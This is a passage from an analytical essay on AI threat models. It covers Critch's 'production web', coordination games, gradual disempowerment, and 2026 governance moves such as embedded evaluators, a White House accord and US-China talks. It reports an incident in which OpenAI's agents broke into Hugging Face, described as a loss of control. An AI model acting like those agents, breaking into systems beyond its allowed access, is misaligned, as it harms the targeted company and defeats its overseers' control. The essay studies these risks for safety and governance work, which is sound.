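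Governments face the problem at step 5 too. Shulman's argument works best when a few powers control most of the technology and each can see that it will be among the victims. It works less well in the early years, when the companies are making all their host countries richer and people still dispute the danger.

### Where another researcher would help most

Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, compared Critch's stories with a similar one that Christiano published a week later. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both relied on a failure of intent alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

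Shah's best guess was that, other things being equal, additional technical research would do more good on intent alignment than on coordination. But he thought this difference usually mattered little compared with a researcher's interest in each topic. He later added that Critch had convinced him it wasn't very important to settle which was better at the margin.

Critch advised new researchers who cared about human extinction to work on multi/multi delegation, where he thought they would do more good. He didn't want Christiano or other established alignment researchers to change fields. He argued that technology companies would pay for alignment anyway because they want their systems to do what they ask. Christiano pointed out that in the story those companies fail to align their systems even though they try.

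Christiano agreed that people would handle many dangers better if they could reach deals more easily, and that some AI research could help. But he expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people, so he preferred work on existing human institutions to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano underestimated how much technical work could help those institutions.

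The reviewer who called the post a distraction from problems of agency cited Kosoy and Christiano in support. Shah's analysis makes that criticism less convincing. If the catastrophe needs both failures, preventing either would help, and the choice between them depends on which is easier. The criticism is stronger if a single AI system with its own goals could cause a catastrophe without any coordination failure, but that is a different scenario from the production web.

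### Who counts as a principal

The formal models share three simplifications that matter for the production web. First, they usually fix the set of principals in advance. Harsanyi's formula adds up the utilities of a given group, and Critch and Russell's theorem concerns principals who settle on a plan before the system starts work. In the production web, firms enter and close, workers leave with their retirement packages, and DAOs may have no obvious human owner. In the future that Critch and Tsimerman describe, robots become legal persons, and the outcome depends heavily on who can join the group. If 1,000 people share a decision equally with 9,000 robots, the people have 10% of the weight, and a procedure that treats every member fairly can still leave the people without enough land. Harsanyi's formula can't determine whether the robots should count as members.

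The focus on market roles that tkgilbert recommended suggests a different kind of model, whose structure could stay the same as individual firms came and went. The model would also have to represent how someone loses a role altogether, as workers do at step 3.

The second simplification is to leave out people who bear an externality. Critch's post quotes a 2020 essay from AI Impacts, a research group, about a man called Bob who uses AI to run his business. Bob gets a great business, the AI system gets the future, and everyone else is worse off. This outcome would count as a success in a model where Bob is the only principal.

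Even a principal can be harmed. A commenter on the post objected that firms try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. Suppose a woman owns 0.1% of a company that makes an extra $10 million by polluting the town where she lives. Her stake gains $10,000. If the pollution does $30,000 of damage to her health, she is $20,000 worse off, but the company's accounts show only the profit. The commenter gave two similar examples: a company that exploits customers who are also shareholders, and one that destroys a competitor its shareholders have also invested in.

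Modellers can easily add neighbours to a weighted sum. But the companies would still need a reason to use the new formula, and the neighbours would need some power to insist on it.

The third simplification is to treat a firm as one principal even when its board no longer directs it. The unity of a highly automated firm may come from software that nobody supervises. Such a firm may still seem to meet Critch and Krueger's condition for being treated as one principal better than an ordinary firm does, because it has no managers left to disagree.

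This affects what other systems learn. Suppose a steel company's AI system tries to learn what a car company wants by studying its orders. If the car company's software writes those orders to maximize output, the steel company's system will learn to help it maximize output. That system serves its customer faithfully, and so does the one that supplies the steel company with ore, so a chain of faithful systems can pass on an objective that no board chose. In the exchange, Critch similarly described a web that as a whole is misaligned with human culture, although each part serves the people who deal with it well enough that they let it continue.

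Christiano would trace the fault to the car company's software, and in this example he would be right. But an evaluator who tests only the steel company's system, and treats the car company as a legitimate principal, will find nothing wrong.

### Preconditions and coordination

Most of this research concerns a *single-system precondition*, a property that one AI system must have before coordination is the only problem left. This is the strongest argument against treating the research as a remedy for the production web, because a system that combines its principals' wishes fairly still has to compete with systems that serve other people, as in the contract-review game.

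Kosoy went further and suggested that single/single alignment might be enough to solve the coordination problem too. The owner of an obedient system could ask it to design a more cooperative one, and uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. She found this plausible but wanted more research on it. The programs that cooperate only when they can prove the other will too fit her argument, because an owner loses little by switching to one. But her argument depends on systems being able to verify one another, and it gives no reason why they would include people outside the deal.

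The strongest counterargument is that shared control can turn a multi/multi problem into a multi/single one. Suppose the two firms in the contract-review game let one system draw up contracts for both, and it maximizes the sum of their profits. That sum is 6 if both firms keep review, 5 if one drops it, and 4 if both do. The system therefore keeps review for both, so combining the firms' preferences solves their coordination problem.

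Each firm could still take its contracts back, drop review and earn 4 instead of 3, so the firms also need a way to commit themselves. The joint system also serves only its own principals. If each firm earns 5 when both drop review, the system drops it because the total of 10 is more than 6, even if bad contracts hurt third parties. Shared control therefore reaches the coordination step when the main parties are few, can commit themselves, and include the people who would be harmed. The production web meets none of these conditions once the algorithm is public and many firms have adopted it.

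*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, sorts these failures into three types: miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways that harm others. The report also lists seven factors that can contribute to such failures, including selection pressures, commitment problems and information asymmetries.

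By these definitions, step 2 is a conflict, because every firm wants to win customers from the others even though all might prefer a slower pace. Competition that eliminates firms with human managers is a selection pressure, and the boards have a commitment problem because they cannot promise one another restraint. The DAOs' division of the planet is closer to collusion, so software that helps rivals keep their promises would make the division easier instead of preventing it.

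## Whether technical research can solve coordination failures at all

The production web could still form even if researchers solved the technical problems and AI systems obeyed their owners, weighed several people's wishes by an agreed rule, and proved to one another that they would keep their promises. Firms would have to choose to use these methods, and some would earn more without them.

### The adoption test

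A cooperative method helps only if each firm or state gains by using it even if its rivals don't use it, or if someone can make all of them use it. This is the *adoption test*. A spam filter passes the first part because it helps its buyer even if nobody else has one. A catalytic converter fails the first part because the driver who pays for it gets little of the benefit, since most of the exhaust they breathe comes from other cars, but it passes the second because governments can require one in every new car.

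Some methods fall in between because they benefit their users only once others have adopted them too. In the contract-review game, each firm earns 3 if both keep human review and 2 if both drop it. Suppose each firm can pay 0.2 for software that proves whether the firm keeps review and lets the firm promise to keep it on the condition that the other firm makes the same promise.

| | Firm B buys the software | Firm B doesn't |
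|---|---|---|
| **Firm A buys the software** | 2.8, 2.8 | 1.8, 2 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | 2, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Firm A should now buy if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will. A believable announcement from B could therefore be enough to make A buy, whereas no announcement would have changed A's decision before the software existed. But if neither firm expects the other to buy, neither will.

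More firms make this much harder. Suppose the promise takes effect only when all ten firms in an industry have joined. A firm that expects each of the others to join independently with probability *q* should buy the software only if *q*⁹ is more than 0.2, which requires *q* to be above 84%. With 100 firms, *q* must be above 98%. Cheaper software lowers these thresholds, and making it free would remove the risk of buying. Technical research can therefore greatly help a few rivals who want to restrain themselves, but in a large industry that newcomers can enter at any time, somebody probably has to impose the method.

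### Optimism, pessimism and precaution in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger ask whether anyone needs to prepare technical solutions for multi/multi delegation before very powerful single/single systems exist. On the optimistic view, nobody does, because people with obedient systems could use treaties and other ordinary means to agree never to build prepotent AI, or to keep it safe if they built it.

One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban CFCs, 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Their other example is the internet protocols developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force, although it has no formal hierarchy and works by "rough consensus and running code".

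The two examples pass the adoption test for different reasons. A computer network that uses the common protocols can reach all the others, so its owner wants to join and has nothing to gain by cheating. The Montreal Protocol faced a conflict of interest, since a country could have let others protect the ozone layer while its own factories kept making CFCs. But the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Competition to automate management is more like the CFC case, but with no obvious substitute that would let a firm keep human managers and still move as fast as its rivals.

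On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger cite the 2010 flash crash and the First World War. Armies in that war had machine guns and mustard gas but had not yet adapted their tactics to these weapons, and unprecedented numbers of soldiers died.

They add a thought experiment in which half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously. But if polluting industries sped up most, people might wreck the environment before anyone could respond, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power by force.

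These examples show that people can fail to foresee how new technology will interact, but they don't show that technical research would have prevented the failures. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far too quickly. This remedy needed both software that could stop trading within seconds and an authority that could apply it to everyone, because a single firm that slowed itself down would have lost money to the others.

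Critch and Krueger end with what they describe as a value judgement, that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They write that the most useful pessimism is the kind that prevents its own predictions from coming true. This is a good argument for preparing, but many people who doubt the value of the technical research could accept it and prepare by other means.

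### Improving institutions

A reader commenting on Critch's November 2020 ratings of research fields wrote that if researchers solved single/single alignment, firms and governments would probably use aligned systems within their existing structures. The reader also expected systems representing individuals to take part in markets and democracies, and asked what dangers would then remain for technical research to reduce.

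This reader thought two kinds of work were valuable. The first was to improve institutions directly, in ways that anticipate AI. Most of that work would not look like AI research, and computer scientists might not be the best people to do it. The second was to improve AI more at tasks that help guide society, such as forecasting the effects of a new law, than at tasks such as writing advertisements.

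Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal AI system amplifies each person's power to act, which doesn't automatically make society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society as well as serving their users. He argued that other people should be able to see how a system works and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing, and the system will add to political instability and competitive pressure. He accepted that a very well-aligned system might redesign itself to meet these conditions because its users would benefit. But he didn't want to rely on that, and thought that building such systems from the start was necessary to reduce extinction risk below about 3%.

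A company can build a product to fit into society, but buyers still have to want it. A bank might buy a transparent system because its regulator and customers insist on transparency, but a hedge fund that profits from secrecy would not.

Another commenter defended the technical research, arguing that nobody knows yet whether AI needs the same institutional reforms as everything else. Experiments might reveal an unusual and damaging way that AI systems coordinate, and a specific new regulation might deal with it. The pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues are now roughly an example of this. Their agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, whereas the main US law against price-fixing requires an agreement. Lawmakers would have to write the remedy, but without the experiments they might not have known what to look for.

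### Leaving the problem to the AI systems

Some people expect aligned superhuman systems to solve the problem for us. Such systems could find agreements that human diplomats would miss, draft treaties that cover thousands of contingencies, and monitor compliance continuously. If this is right, single/single alignment is the only technical problem people have to solve themselves. Vanessa Kosoy makes a version of this argument, suggesting that the owner of an obedient system could ask it to design a more cooperative one.

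Torges disagrees. He thinks a world with several transformative AI systems has its own existential risk, a catastrophic bargaining failure between them. In his view, aligning the systems with their owners doesn't reduce this risk enough, and people can't safely leave the systems to solve it. He argues that developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will come after them, although he doesn't think developers are certain to succeed.

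The patent dispute between two firms' agents shows how less capable negotiators could do better. If one agent irreversibly commits itself to insisting on its claim, the other does best to yield. Each agent therefore gains by committing first. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, they end up in the lawsuit they were both trying to avoid. More intelligent agents are better at seeing the advantage of committing early, but they can't undo the commitments afterwards. Developers could rule out such commitments before they build the agents. They may also find it easier to agree on fair terms at that stage, because neither knows yet whose system will be stronger.

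The optimists can reply that an intelligent agent would see this danger too and wait. That is plausible if each agent can verify that the other is waiting, which requires the kind of inspection that researchers working on binding agreements are trying to develop. The agents also can't negotiate a treaty until they are running and their owners have trusted them with enough power to make binding promises, so people have to get through that period without one.

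Torges suggests three ways to help: making developers aware of the problem, making it easier for them to reach agreements, and arranging development so that it goes well even if they never become aware of the problem. All three are at least partly matters of governance.

### Losing influence while every system obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, describes a way for humanity to lose control without any AI system disobeying its owner or seeking power. Its argument has four steps:

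1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.
3. People lose the influence that came from being needed. They may still have votes and legal rights, but those who hold power have less reason to respect them.
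4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in another. Rich automated firms can influence governments, for example, and the people who would object have less money and a smaller audience.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing wages. If half of the workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If automation reduces the share from wages to 10%, the same strike costs it only 5% of its revenue. The workers have lost most of their bargaining power, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone.

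This resembles the loss of trade leverage in ARCHES but extends the idea to politics and culture. It also avoids the weakest part of the production web, the unexplained change in the companies' objectives at step 4. The companies could keep earning profits for shareholders, and governments could keep pursuing national strength, while both became steadily less responsive to most people.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several kinds of remedy. Researchers could measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. Governments could limit the influence of AI by reserving some decisions for humans and taxing revenue from AI. Societies could strengthen human influence through faster democratic procedures and AI systems that represent ordinary people's interests. Researchers could also study how to keep a whole civilization, as well as each of its AI systems, aligned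 with human interests.

Measurement easily passes the adoption test, because one university can publish figures without anyone's permission. A tax on AI revenue is harder to adopt, because a country that introduces it alone may lose companies to countries that don't, as in version 1c of the production web.

People have most of their influence in the early years, when the harm still seems remote. This weakens the most natural reply, that people would see the harm coming and vote to stop it, especially if honest AI advisers explained the danger. Carl Shulman's similar argument about governments and the production web has the same weakness.

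Another reply is that people who no longer work can live on what they own, since the income from machines would go to the humans who own them. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, and the theory predicts that the state will have less reason to protect people who contribute little. Many people also own almost nothing. If a few thousand owners remained rich and powerful, AI would not have displaced all humans, but most people would still have lost their influence.

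A third reply is to accept the mechanism but dispute its importance. If an AI system with its own goals is likely to seize power within a few years, a decline that takes decades won't have time to happen. This disagreement is about timing and how hard alignment is, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't settle it.

Critch had already turned to building AI for healthcare because of a similar concern, which he explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He feared "industrial dehumanization", in which industries gradually come to serve one another instead of people. Healthcare can't easily do that, because its purpose is to look after human bodies. He hoped that successful AI companies in industries like healthcare would keep part of the economy committed to human welfare.

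This plan passes the first part of the adoption test, since a company can profit from good healthcare whatever other companies do. It also depends less on treaties than anything else Critch has recommended. But a healthcare company needs patients who can pay, or a government that pays for them. If people lose their income and political influence, the company will lose its customers. Building human-centred industries can slow that loss and give some powerful companies an interest in resisting it, but it can't replace policies that preserve people's incomes.

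### Tools that institutions need

A middle position is that technical research can't make rivals cooperate, but it can supply the tools that institutions need to enforce cooperation. Detection is the clearest example. In the contract-review game, a fine of just over 1 deters violations only if inspectors catch every one. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, which is more than the firm could pay out of profits of 2 to 4. If better monitoring raises the rate to one in two, a fine of just over 2 is enough, and the regulator can enforce the rule without new legal powers.

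Monitoring also depends on access, which institutions have to arrange. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about AI companies. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version would not have caught the behaviour behind this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also cannot reveal dangers that come from how a company uses a model internally or from gaps in its own monitoring.

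Apollo Research wants *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Better tests are of limited use to people who aren't allowed to run them at the right time. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would match that commitment.

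The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. METR's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

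The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to employees | The company encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved in advance |
| Publishing findings | The company can't block publication but can ask to remove narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
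| Using what employees say | No special restriction reported | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| Explaining what is missing | METR can describe removals and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how removals or refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |

Several researchers complained that OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships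 over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme instead to a later, weaker agreement with the White House. Some of the access is still substantial. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities for that work. But the pilots are short. Apollo's six people will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

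Evaluators' independence is another concern. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to use evaluators that they don't own, have no other significant business with, and don't pay according to the findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

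This episode gives the adoption test limited support. Anthropic could gain trust by admitting evaluators before its rivals did, without having to train models more slowly. OpenAI copied the idea but kept more control over the parts that could embarrass it. Amodei's second step, coordinating on pace, is a harder test because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers. Embedded evaluators could eventually help by confirming that rivals are keeping an agreement, but only after the companies have made one.

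On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord that asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The four layers concern each company's own safety, and none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI.

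The companies that signed the accord have since agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Public deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force created on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI after 120 days, around the end of January. The task force could recommend binding rules, but its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

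Courts can also put pressure on companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can make one company pay for harm it caused, but much of the harm in the production web comes too late to be compensated.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

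Amodei's third step depends on governments, especially those of the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. After a summit in September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American aims were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

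These aims do well on the adoption test. A state that learns early about a rival's runaway AI system can protect itself, and it gives up little by reporting its own accidents if the other side does the same. These aims are also much easier to achieve than a limit on development, which would require each side to trust that the other was not secretly breaking it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement does not appear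 in any of the written statements released after the talks.

Even a written version would be hard to enforce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. He also warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on what the machine recommends. An army that pauses for human judgement may lose to one that doesn't, just as a firm that keeps human review loses customers. An outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or approved it in half a second. Technical research could make a real difference if it produced a way to verify meaningful human involvement without revealing military secrets.

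The two governments' other actions show how far they are from agreeing on pace. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and China objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. In the same week, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

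Bessent called an American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and estimated that China was probably many years behind in making chips, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If other American officials share that estimate, it is a large obstacle to any agreement on equal terms. In the earlier example of two racing teams, each refused an even split of a shared project once it was 80% sure of winning. Better verification would let each government check that the other was keeping to a common limit, but it would not give the side that expects to win a reason to accept one.
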